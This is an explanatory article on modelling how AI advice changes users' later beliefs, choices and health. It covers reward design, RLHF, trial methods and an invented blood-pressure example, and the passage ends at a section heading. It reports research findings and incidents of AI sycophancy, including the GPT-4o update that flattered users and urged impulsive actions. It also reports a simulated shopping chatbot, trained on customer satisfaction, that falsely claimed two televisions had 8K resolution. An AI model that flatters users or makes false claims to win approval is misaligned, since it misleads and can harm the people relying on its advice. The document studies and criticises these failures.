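# Modeling how AI advice changes a user's later state and choices

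## Why a user's immediate reaction is a poor guide to what advice does

People ask AI systems such as ChatGPT about their symptoms, money and quarrels. The value of the advice depends mostly on its *downstream outcome*, meaning whether the person follows it and how that turns out. But developers mostly collect *immediate feedback*, a rating or preference that someone gives at the end of the conversation, before acting on the advice. Research on the effects of AI advice studies how an answer changes a user's later beliefs, choices and circumstances, and how to judge or train a system on those changes. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Google, calls the current reliance on short-term signals "alignment myopia".

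### An invented case

In this example, the user and all the numbers are invented. A user with high blood pressure gets side effects from her tablets and asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking them. The chatbot might tell her that she can pause the tablets if she feels well (the permissive answer), or it might explain the risk of stopping and suggest that she ask her prescriber about switching to another drug (the careful answer). Many users like her each get one of these answers at random.

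| Answer | Mean rating (out of 5) | Still on treatment after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 4.6 | 41% |
| Careful | 4.0 | 74% |

Users rate the permissive answer 0.6 of a point higher than the careful one, but it leaves 59 users in every hundred untreated, compared with 26 for the careful answer. A developer who sees only the ratings will pick the permissive answer.

### How ratings become training

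A *policy* is a rule that determines how likely each reply is in each situation. Here, the policy is a language model with its instructions. Asked the tablet question, it might give the permissive answer 30% of the time and the careful one 70%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes these probabilities. People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers commonly train a second model to predict those judgments. The second model can then score any new answer, and that score is the *reward*.

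OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the rest of the training loop. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Companies now train on much else, including synthetic data built from written specifications, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) points out that human feedback is still central.

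The effect on the invented case takes two lines of arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability of the permissive answer:

- mean rating = 4.0 + 0.6*p*
- share still on treatment = 74% − 33*p* percentage points

If training on ratings alone raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.9, the mean rating rises from 4.18 to 4.54. The share on treatment drops from about 64% to 44%, but the training loop doesn't measure that drop.

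A reward that did register it would have to follow the user for a while. Her *user state* is the set of facts about her that shape later choices and outcomes, such as her beliefs, intentions, habits and health. The *horizon* is the length of time after the advice over which outcomes count, three months in this case. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, write the value of a piece of advice to the user as a sum over that period:

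*U* = Σ γ^*t* · *r*(*s*_*t*, *a*_*t*), for *t* from *k* to *k* + *N*

The conversation ends at time *k*, and the horizon is *N* steps long. At each step, *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the user's action, *r* is how good that step is for her given her preferences, and γ is a discount that lets later steps count for less. The user gives an end-of-chat rating at time *k*, when almost all of the sum is still to come.

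A *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same user had she received the other answer. Nobody can observe it for a single person, so trials of AI advice assign answers at random and compare groups. Ordinary chat logs lack this random assignment, so comparisons based on them are open to *confounding*, in which a common cause affects both the advice and the outcome. For example, a user who says she feels fine and has already skipped a week of tablets may be more likely to get the permissive answer, and she was already more likely to quit whatever the chatbot told her. Permissive answers would then look more harmful in the logs than they are.

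### The user cannot yet see the outcome

High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms. A week after stopping her medication, the user may well feel better because the side effects have gone, and she rated the advice even earlier than that.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to collect users' ratings of chatbot answers right after the conversation and again when an email on a related subject arrived, on average 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 conversations with both ratings, and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had presented ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues as certain, until one of them explained that the policy no longer applied.

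This evidence is thin. The study had eight participants, and most of the captured conversations concerned homework. Of the five reported dimensions, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and five independent tests on pure noise would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time. A related email also doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice.

Sharma and colleagues, two of the four at the AI company Anthropic, had far more data, with over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations with the potential to leave users with false beliefs, value judgments that were not really their own, or actions out of line with their values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. When the transcript contained signs that the harm had already happened,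 approval depended on the kind of harm. It fell well below average when users had acted, for instance by sending a message that the AI had drafted, and these users often voiced regret. Approval stayed above average when users had taken on a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false.

One would expect that split if ratings reflect harm only after the user has noticed it. But the comparison is observational, and Sharma and colleagues say they don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply.

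A user may not notice for months that advice has harmed them. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department afraid that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He developed hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital before going home in stable condition. Any rating he gave ChatGPT at the time of the advice would have come before the symptoms.

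The diagnosis is solid, but the chatbot's role in causing the illness is much less certain. The man's doctors never saw his chat log and could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and noted that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. He could have received a similar answer, but nobody can now establish whether he did, or whether it mentioned that the swap suits cleaning products and not food. He had studied nutrition in college, regarded the change as a personal experiment and already kept an extremely restrictive diet, so he might have chosen bromide without any chatbot. A single case also can't show how often such advice does harm. Newspapers were less careful, and *Bromine and Bromism* (2025), in Psychiatric Times, describes one headline as sensationalizing a less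 dramatic article.

### The answer shapes what the user expects

Advice influences the user's guess about how it will turn out. "Pause if you feel well", for example, also reassures the user, and that reassurance raises the rating. Collecting more ratings therefore won't cancel the errors, as it could if they were random.

Liang and colleagues model a user's on-the-spot rating of advice as an estimate of *U* based on her beliefs about the world, which the conversation has just changed. A policy can therefore earn more reward either by improving what happens to her or by making her more optimistic about it, and the second is often easier. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimize for it.

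They tested the argument in a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer, played by another language model, had to ask about them. They scored each purchase by its true usefulness. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. They then trained the chatbot on the customers' immediate judgments.

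Satisfaction rose steadily during training, but true usefulness fell until it was negative, meaning the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, when neither did. Satisfaction and usefulness also diverged in simulated restaurant and course advice. Because language models played the customers, the experiment doesn't measure how quickly real people would be deceived, but it shows that the incentive to satisfy customers is strong enough to produce false claims without anyone asking for them. Liang and colleagues propose hindsight feedback, in which raters see a simulated outcome before they rate.

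### Pleasant answers are liked for their own sake

People like agreeable answers partly because they enjoy hearing that they are right, which has nothing to do with predictions. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured its effects in three experiments with 2,405 people.

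In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made sycophantic or not. In all three, the flattered participants felt more strongly that they were right. They were also less willing to apologize or put things right, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the live chats. Yet they rated the flattering replies as better and trusted their source more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same title, report that participants rated the quality of flattering replies 9% higher in both an imagined dispute and the live chats.

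Participants who only imagined a dispute had no real outcome to hope for, so false optimism probably explains little of their preference. The experiments used a questionnaire to measure how willing people were to make amends, but did not follow up to see who apologized.

Meta has tried rewarding a pleasant reaction directly. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict hearts and added its score to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in a live test, each on at least a million prompts. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its tone became bubblier, and the share of replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%,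 since people tend to leave a heart as they sign off. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, which would matter a good deal to someone asking about her tablets, because a sensible answer begins by asking which tablets and which side effects she means.

A bias in users' raw reactions doesn't necessarily carry over in full to the reward. Sharma and colleagues took a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts that invited a user to surrender her judgment. Picking by its score barely changed the rate of disempowering responses. Such a model doesn't correct the problem, but it favors disempowering responses much less than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do. How far the bias carries over therefore depends heavily on how much weight a developer gives to each signal.

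### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave users' immediate reactions too much weight in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. It released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Its training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

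The checks before release relied on the same kind of evidence. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the user data and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

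OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake. The company made several changes at once, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed, and it published no figures on what users did afterward. The episode is good evidence that a model can pass tests of user approval while giving worse advice, but it provides little evidence about how much harm followed.

By August, OpenAI was instead promising, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), to better measure "real-world usefulness over the long term", not just whether people liked an answer in the moment. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

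Return visits cover a longer period than a thumbs-up, but they have much the same weakness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, a version of the April update won its A/B tests because users came back more often. The flattered participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were also more inclined to use the same model again. A user who has stopped her tablets, feels fine and remembers a friendly answer has good reason to come back with her next question.

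## Choosing the user state, the outcome and the time horizon

Ratings and return visits don't record what happens to a user between conversations. To model that, a developer has to decide which facts about the user to track, which results to count as good, and how long to measure them. These decisions can change how harmful a piece of advice appears, and sometimes which of two answers looks better.

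### From a reply to the next question

A reply affects a user's health through a chain of events. The user who asks about her tablets reads the answer and takes some understanding from it, perhaps that stopping is risky. She forms an intention, such as phoning her prescriber, and then acts on it or doesn't. What she does next leads to an outcome, such as controlled or uncontrolled blood pressure. Weeks later she may ask the chatbot another question, which will depend on what has happened since.

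Advice can fail at any step in the chain, and the remedy depends on which step failed. If she misread a correct answer, the chatbot should word it more clearly. If she understood it and meant to phone but never did, clearer wording won't help, though a reminder might. These failures look the same in a model that contains only the reply and the final outcome.

The usual mathematical form for such a chain is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has five parts:

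- *s* is the user state. The chatbot has no direct access to it, which is why the process is only "partially observable".
- *a* is the chatbot's reply. (In the earlier formula for *U*, *a* was the user's action. Here her actions are part of how her state changes.)
- *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the transition probability, the chance that a user in state *s* who gets reply *a* is in state *s′* at the next step.
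- *o* is the observation, meaning whatever the chatbot receives from her, such as a new message.
- *r*(*s*) is the reward, a number for how good it is for her to be in state *s*.

The policy chooses each reply based on the observations so far. Its value is the expected sum of rewards up to the horizon.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the reply. So the state has to include anything in her past that still matters, such as a bad experience when she stopped her tablets once before. But every added fact makes the model harder to estimate. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible states, and each state needs its own transition probabilities for each reply.

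### The tablet case as a monthly model

The simplest useful version has two states, on treatment and off treatment, and moves in steps of one month. A user who is off treatment restarts with probability 0.05 each month, whichever answer she got. A user who is on treatment stops with probability 0.10 each month after the careful answer and 0.28 after the permissive one. If *x* is the share of users on treatment this month, next month's share is

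*x′* = (1 − stopping probability) · *x* + 0.05 · (1 − *x*)

Everyone starts on treatment, so *x* begins at 1. With the careful answer, *x* falls to 0.90, then 0.815, then 0.743. With the permissive answer, it falls to 0.72, then 0.532, then 0.407. The final values round to the 74% and 41% in the original example.

The chatbot can't observe which users have stopped, but it can estimate the probability that each one has. *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (Niño-Mora and Pellitero García, 2026) uses this two-state structure to decide which patients a clinic should contact when it can't contact everyone. Without contact, the estimated probability *x* that a patient has lapsed becomes *p* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*x* in the next period, where *p* is the chance of lapsing and *q* the chance of recovering unaided. With *p* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.05, the estimate for a user who got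 the careful answer rises from 0 to 10%, 18.5% and 26% over three months without contact. Contact reveals a patient's true state and, in the paper's model, also helps lapsed patients resume treatment. In the paper's simulations, choosing patients only by immediate gain could do substantially worse than a rule that also counted later periods, especially when the clinic could make few contacts.

Transition probabilities estimated from records of past behavior can be misleading. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes tuberculosis patients in India who tended to have a period of good adherence after missing doses. Health workers had probably noticed the missed doses and intervened, but the data did not include those interventions. In the tablet case, a restart probability of 0.05 might similarly depend on nurses phoning people who fail to collect a prescription, in which case it would be too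 high for users whom nobody phones.

### How the horizon changes the effect

Running the same model for longer gives different answers to the question of how much harm the permissive answer does.

| Months after the advice | On treatment, careful | On treatment, permissive | Gap (points) | Treatment lost so far (months per user) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 72% | 18 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 74% | 41% | 33 | 0.8 |
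| 5 | 63% | 27% | 36 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 43% | 16% | 27 | 3.7 |
| Long run | 33% | 15% | 18 | keeps growing |

The gap between the two groups is widest at five months and then narrows, because many users in the careful group eventually stop too. A developer who checks only after one month, or only after several years, will see about half the largest gap. The total amount of lost treatment, however, keeps rising. If damage from high blood pressure builds up over time, the total is the better measure, because a user who restarts in December has still gone untreated for most of the year.

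The twelve-month figures also depend on an assumption that the developer can't check with three months of data. The model assumes that the permissive answer permanently raises the user's chance of stopping treatment, as if she never forgot it or heard anything different. If its influence instead ends after three months, and her stopping probability then drops to 0.10, the three-month result is still 41%. But at twelve months 35% of the permissive group are on treatment, and the gap is 8 points instead of 27. The developer can only choose between these versions by following users for longer or finding out how long they keep believing the advice.

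Some treatments have a fixed length that can serve as the time horizon. *Collapsing Bandits and Their Application to Public Health Interventions* (2020) sums tuberculosis patients' adherence over 180 days, the length of a first-line course of treatment. Blood-pressure treatment often has no end date, so the developer has to choose a horizon. A longer horizon captures more of the harm but delays the result, and the company may have replaced the chatbot by then.

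### Which outcome to count

So far the reward has been one point for each month on treatment. That is only one of several outcomes a developer could use.

| Outcome | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical events, such as strokes | The harm that doctors prescribe the tablets to prevent | Most of the effect, unless the study is very large or very long |
| Adherence | Whether she takes the treatment | Whether the treatment is right for her |
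| Self-reported well-being | Side effects, worry, daily life | Damage that causes no symptoms |
| Later endorsement of the advice | Regret or gratitude once she has seen some results | Harm she hasn't noticed |
| Return to the product | Continued use | Whether the advice helped |

Clinical events matter most, but they are rare. Suppose that users on treatment have a 1% yearly risk of a stroke or heart attack, and untreated users 1.5% (both figures invented). With the permissive answer, each user loses 3.7 months of treatment in the first year, which raises her average risk by about 0.15 percentage points. A trial would need roughly 84,000 users for each answer to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, by the usual rule of thumb. It would need fewer than 50 for each answer to detect the difference in adherence at twelve months.

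Adherence is an appealing outcome to measure, but Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that it can ignore whether the treatment is beneficial. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, discuss a published case in which the treatment was not beneficial. An 87-year-old woman with high blood pressure and heart disease often failed to take her medicines as prescribed. One of them, diltiazem, was causing swelling. She took furosemide for the swelling and potassium chloride for a potassium deficiency that the furosemide made worse. This is a *prescribing cascade*, in which doctors mistake a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribe another drug for it. Her physician replaced the diltiazem, cut the furosemide and simplified the rest, which treated both her heart condition and the swelling. An app that rewarded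 her for taking every tablet on the original list would have encouraged the cascade.

The tablet user's side effects may also mean she is on the wrong drug, so "on treatment" has to include any suitable drug. If it meant only her current tablets, the model would count it as a failure when a user followed the careful answer, saw her prescriber and switched successfully. A better model would have a separate state for users who have switched, and give it a higher reward than staying on a drug despite side effects. It would also have to allow for users whose prescriber has good reason to take them off medication altogether.

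Self-reported well-being would reflect the side effects that adherence leaves out, but for this user it would be misleading at first, because she feels better after stopping. If she is asked months later whether the advice was good, she can consider more of what happened, but the advice may have changed the standards she judges it by. A return visit is even harder to interpret, because people come back both when advice has worked and when their problem persists, and platforms have their own reasons for wanting them back.

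Apps can target a convenient outcome even when the health goal is clear. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial that aimed to reduce sodium intake among people with high blood pressure. In one arm, an algorithm decided when to send reminders, and its target was whether the participant would open the app within 30 minutes. That target gives the algorithm fast feedback, but a participant can open the app without eating less sodium.

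A developer can combine several outcomes into one reward, but then has to choose how much each one counts. Data can't determine, for example, how many months of unpleasant side effects are worth a given reduction in the risk of stroke. Zhao recommends varying the definition of the reward as a main part of the analysis. If small changes to it lead to very different policies, the developer hasn't yet specified the problem well enough to choose between them. Zhao also advises against expressing absolute clinical prohibitions only as large penalties, because enough reward elsewhere can outweigh a penalty.

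### Grading the text of a reply

Most evaluations of medical AI avoid these choices by grading the reply and never following a patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the most careful, a benchmark called NOHARM. The researchers built it from 100 real consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care wrote to specialists. They altered details to protect patients' identities and added ten variants of each case, for 1,100 tasks in all. Language models suggested good and bad actions, which the researchers condensed into 4,249 options. Three physicians rated each option for appropriateness and for the harm that could result from taking or omitting it.

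An automated grader then compares each AI system's recommendations with these ratings. A system makes an error of commission when it recommends something inappropriate, and an error of omission when it leaves out something the physicians thought necessary. The main score combines correctness and completeness. It gives a severe harm 24 times the weight of a mild one, and a harm counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

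The revised version of July 2026 covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. The worst system made an error that could cause severe harm in 24.6% of cases. The best, AMBOSS's LiSA, did so in 2.9%, according to the company's own report, *Independent benchmark* (2026). Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the language models. Over 80% of the severe errors were errors of omission. LiSA's overall score was 86.15%, and by November a model from Medscape had reached 88.6%, according to PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results* (2026). *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses a jury of language models instead of physicians to make such grading cheaper.

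This kind of grading would probably get the tablet case right, because physicians would mark the permissive answer down for encouraging her to stop and for failing to suggest another drug. It also works before release, so a developer can reject a dangerous reply without exposing anyone to it. But it can't be used to estimate the stopping probabilities of 0.10 and 0.28. Two careful answers with the same medical content would get the same grade, even if one was so long that most users stopped reading halfway and did what they had already planned. Wu and colleagues say that their harm rates are not rates of real clinical events.

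They also ran a randomized study in which 101 physicians wrote management plans for cases from the benchmark, sometimes with help from GPT-5.4 and sometimes with only conventional resources. The AI's help improved their plans, but the physicians often left out its valuable recommendations. If they had included all of them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the AI's own advice. If trained doctors leave out this much good advice, a good grade for a reply is weak evidence of how much of it a patient will follow. The study measured only written plans, so it doesn't show what would have happened to a patient.

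Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI as a whole has this gap. They start from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models. Of the 789 that nominally concerned treatment, 702 took guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable treatment benchmarks that used real patients' outcomes.

Their criticism of expert opinion applies even when experts and graders agree. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, GPT-4.1 grades replies against criteria that clinicians wrote, and OpenAI found that it agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid looked at 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether a reply was factually correct. All three agreed in 3,380 cases (66.2%). If the unanimous judgments are right and GPT-4.1 is wrong in every other case, its accuracy is 66.2%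 and the clinicians' is 87.6%. If GPT-4.1 is right every time, its accuracy is 100% and theirs is 78.5%. The agreement figures are the same either way, so they can't show whether GPT-4.1 grades well or badly.

Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train models on long-term patient records and test them on the results of randomized experiments. They concede that most record databases aren't ready for this and that trials have their own flaws, so they recommend a gradual shift. Their proposal would improve predictions of how a treatment affects a patient, but it would do less to improve predictions of how advice affects the user's choices. A model could predict the effects of every blood-pressure drug perfectly and still explain them in a way that leads users to stop taking theirs.

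### Delayed effects in mobile health

A reminder from a health app may help the user today but make them more likely to ignore the next one. Many apps that send these reminders use a *bandit* algorithm, which learns which action brings the best immediate reward in each situation. Bandits are simple and reliable with little data, but they don't account for how an action changes the user's later state.

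Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, worked on this problem for Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decides whether to send a message. Let *V* be the most reward that a user can still bring from a given state onward. Sending is the better choice when

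immediate gain from sending > E[*V* | don't send] − E[*V* | send]

where E stands for the expected value. The right-hand side is the future value lost by sending, and an ordinary bandit treats it as zero. The Oralytics team had too little data to estimate it, so they put a simple penalty in its place. The algorithm's reward is the user's brushing quality, roughly the seconds she brushes without pressing too hard, minus a cost for sending too many messages. They planned to subtract 100 for a message to someone who already brushes well and has recently received messages more than about half the time. They would subtract another 100 for anyone above about 80%.

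They tested different penalties on simulated users who became less responsive after too many messages and could recover after a week. The algorithm with no penalty did worst in every setting, both for the average user and for those who brushed poorly. But the test favored the penalty, because the simulated users lost interest at exactly the thresholds that triggered it. The brushing data behind the simulation also came from just 13 people who had received no messages, so the researchers had to assume how people would respond to them. The result shows that a crude penalty can stand in for a delayed effect when the designers have guessed the effect correctly. The algorithm has since gone into a clinical trial, which *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) cites.

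Delayed effects can also pass through other people. *Reinforcement Learning on Dyads to Enhance Medication Adherence* (Xu, Jajal and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for adolescents and young adults who must take medication twice a day after a stem cell transplant, usually with help from a relative. The app can message the patient twice a day and the relative once a day, and can offer the two of them a game once a week. The design starts from a causal diagram in which the game adds to the patient's burden this week, which lowers adherence, but should improve the relationship and so raise adherence next week. Messages to the relative help the patient even more indirectly, by reducing distress and so improving the relationship.

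The diagram defines the user state, which includes burden, distress and the quality of the relationship. It leaves out links that the team thought were too weak to detect in noisy data. The diagram also determines what the algorithm rewards. Judging a message to the relative by its effect on adherence would take too long, so the reward for that message is the predicted improvement in the relationship.

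In simulations based on 171 real pairs of patients and relatives, the approach raised adherence by about 3% compared with sending messages at random. The researchers had again set the size of the effects by hand, so the simulations show how quickly the algorithm learns if the diagram is right, but only a trial can test the diagram itself. An advice chatbot also has far more actions to learn about than these apps, which only choose whether to send a message. It can word its answer about the tablets in countless ways, and no developer can measure a separate stopping probability for each.

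## Measuring what people do after receiving AI advice

The monthly stopping probabilities in the tablet example, 0.10 after the careful answer and 0.28 after the permissive one, are invented. Estimating real ones requires giving different answers to different users and checking months later who is still taking medication. Most of the recent trials of AI advice are much shorter, and some end with the conversation.

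### Setting up a trial

A developer can randomly assign each user one version of an answer. This spreads motivated users, forgetful users and users who have already half stopped about evenly across the groups, or *arms*, so any later difference between the arms must come from either the answers or luck. The developer should randomize by user rather than by message, because a user who gets the permissive answer on Monday and the careful one on Thursday doesn't belong to either arm.

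Running this trial with the permissive answer would be unethical because the developer already expects that answer to harm people. A real trial would compare two answers that both seem safe, such as the careful answer and a new version that also offers to draft a message to the prescriber. Their effects will probably be similar, so the trial would need many participants to detect a difference.

Suppose 75% of users stay on treatment after the current answer, and the developer hopes that the new one will raise this to 78%. The usual formula for the number of people in each arm is

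*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that a trial of two equally good answers finds a "significant" difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.75 and 0.78, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3591 / 0.0009, or about 3,130 people per arm.

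| Rates to tell apart | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 41% and 74% | 32 |
| 75% and 85% | 250 |
| 75% and 80% | 1,090 |
| 75% and 78% | 3,130 |
| 75% and 76% | 29,000 |

Large platforms reach such numbers in routine A/B tests, but researchers who pay their participants usually can't.

The developer also has to decide what the comparison group gets. If it gets no AI, the trial tests whether the advice beats what people do on their own, but any gain might come from having something to talk to. A chat of the same length about another subject controls for that. To study the style of the advice, the developer needs an arm with a different style, and the choice of that style affects how the result can be interpreted. In the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbot either endorsed what the user had done or disapproved of it. Participants who got endorsement were less willing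 to apologize, but without a neutral arm, part of that gap could come from disapproval making the other group more willing. The researchers had found that readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

A longer follow-up can capture more of the effect, as in the monthly model, but more people also drop out. This *attrition* can undo the randomization. Suppose 5% of each arm never answer the final survey, and among those who do, 78% of the new-answer arm and 75% of the other arm are still taking their tablets. If all the missing users in the new-answer arm have stopped and all those in the other arm have not, the true rates are 74.1% and 76.3%, and the new answer is worse. Such an extreme pattern is unlikely, but a milder version is possible even when both arms lose the same number of people, because different kinds of people may leave each arm.

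Finally, researchers need to find out what users did. Asking them is easy, but a user who has stopped taking her tablets may not want to admit it. Pharmacy records show whether she collected the next packet, but not whether she took the tablets. In some studies, raters predict the effects of advice instead, with no follow-up. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) had people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, compare popular Reddit replies with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters preferred the models' replies, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. The researchers did not follow up with the people who had asked for help, so the rankings reflect what the raters expected the advice to do.

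### The UK trial of personal advice

The most direct evidence on whether people act on a chatbot's advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers recruited 2,302 adults who roughly matched the UK population. Most of them discussed a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 95% came back two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they felt.

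The trial used a 2×2×2 design, with eight groups covering every on/off combination of three chatbot features: a prompt that emphasized safety; a prompt for specific, actionable advice; and access to personal information, including the participant's questionnaire answers. This design is efficient because every participant in the eight groups counts toward all three comparisons. A ninth group, the control, talked to the chatbot about hobbies or interests.

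At follow-up, 75.6% of the people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, a difference of 16 points (95% interval 10 to 22). The chatbot also made suggestions in the hobby chats, about 0.4 per exchange, so this result compares two kinds of advice and doesn't show how many people would have done the same thing without any. Someone the chatbot told to talk to her manager may have been about to do so anyway. To measure the effect of getting advice at all, the trial would have needed a group that described the same problems, got no suggestions and later answered questions about the same actions.

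The researchers used GPT-4o to grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each chat's main piece of advice was. Even when the stakes were highest, more than 60% of participants reported following the advice. The researchers found no clear relationship between the stakes and whether participants reported following the advice, and they worry that users don't become more cautious when more is at risk. However, the problems were mostly everyday ones, and few chats reached the top of the scale.

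Personal information raised the share of people who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The interval runs from 0.2 to 8 points, so the effect could be close to zero. Luettgau and colleagues did no formal power analysis before the trial. By the formula above, a trial with roughly 950 people per group has only about a 55% chance of detecting a true gap of four points. When power is this low, statistically significant effects tend to be overestimates. Neither of the other two features detectably changed how many people reported following the advice, although the prompt for actionable advice did make the chatbot give slightly more of it.

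The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower (interval −0.07 to 0.04), so the advice had brought no lasting gain over a chat about hobbies. People who received personalized advice scored slightly higher (by 0.05) than those who received unpersonalized advice, but no higher than the hobby group. In every group, about 6% to 8% of participants crossed the clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between groups. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did.

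The participants also used a safer system than people ordinarily use. A second model screened every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. Without that filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The filter matched expert judgments 96% of the time, but there was only slight to fair agreement among the experts, and the researchers had removed the examples on which they disagreed most. The 96% match is therefore weaker evidence for the low harm rate than it appears.

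### Why advice-followers do better

Well-being at follow-up was 0.11 points higher among people who followed the advice than among people who didn't. Participants chose whether to follow it, and that choice depends on what kind of person they are, so the difference doesn't show that the advice worked.

In a hypothetical group of 100 users who get the careful answer about their tablets, following the advice has no effect. Fifty are motivated to look after their health. Of these, 45 follow the advice, and 80% do well whether or not they follow it. Among the other fifty, 25 follow the advice, and 40% do well either way. Then 46 of the 70 followers do well (66%), compared with 14 of the 30 non-followers (47%), so the advice appears to improve outcomes by 19 points even though it has no effect.

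The UK trial contains two signs of this problem. In the hobby group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies also did better than those who didn't, and the gap of 0.17 points was at least as large as in the advice groups. The followers were also already ahead immediately after the conversation, before they had time to follow anything, so following the advice can't have caused that early lead. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that followers may have been more ready to make changes in their lives, or that people who like to please researchers report both following advice and feeling better.

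The safe comparison is between everyone assigned to one answer and everyone assigned to the other, regardless of what they did afterward. Statisticians call this an *intention-to-treat* analysis. It estimates the effect of giving the advice, and giving the advice is the part a developer controls.

Random assignment can sometimes reveal the effect of following the advice as well. Suppose the offer to draft a message raises the share of users who contact their prescriber from 40% to 60%, and the share still on treatment from 75% to 78%. For every 20 additional users who make contact, 3 more stay on treatment, so contact raises the chance of staying on treatment by 15 percentage points among the users whom the offer prompted. This *instrumental variable* estimate assumes that the offer affects treatment only by prompting contact and that it discourages nobody from making contact. If the new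 wording also makes users more worried about stopping, the estimate is too high.

### Flattery and repeated use

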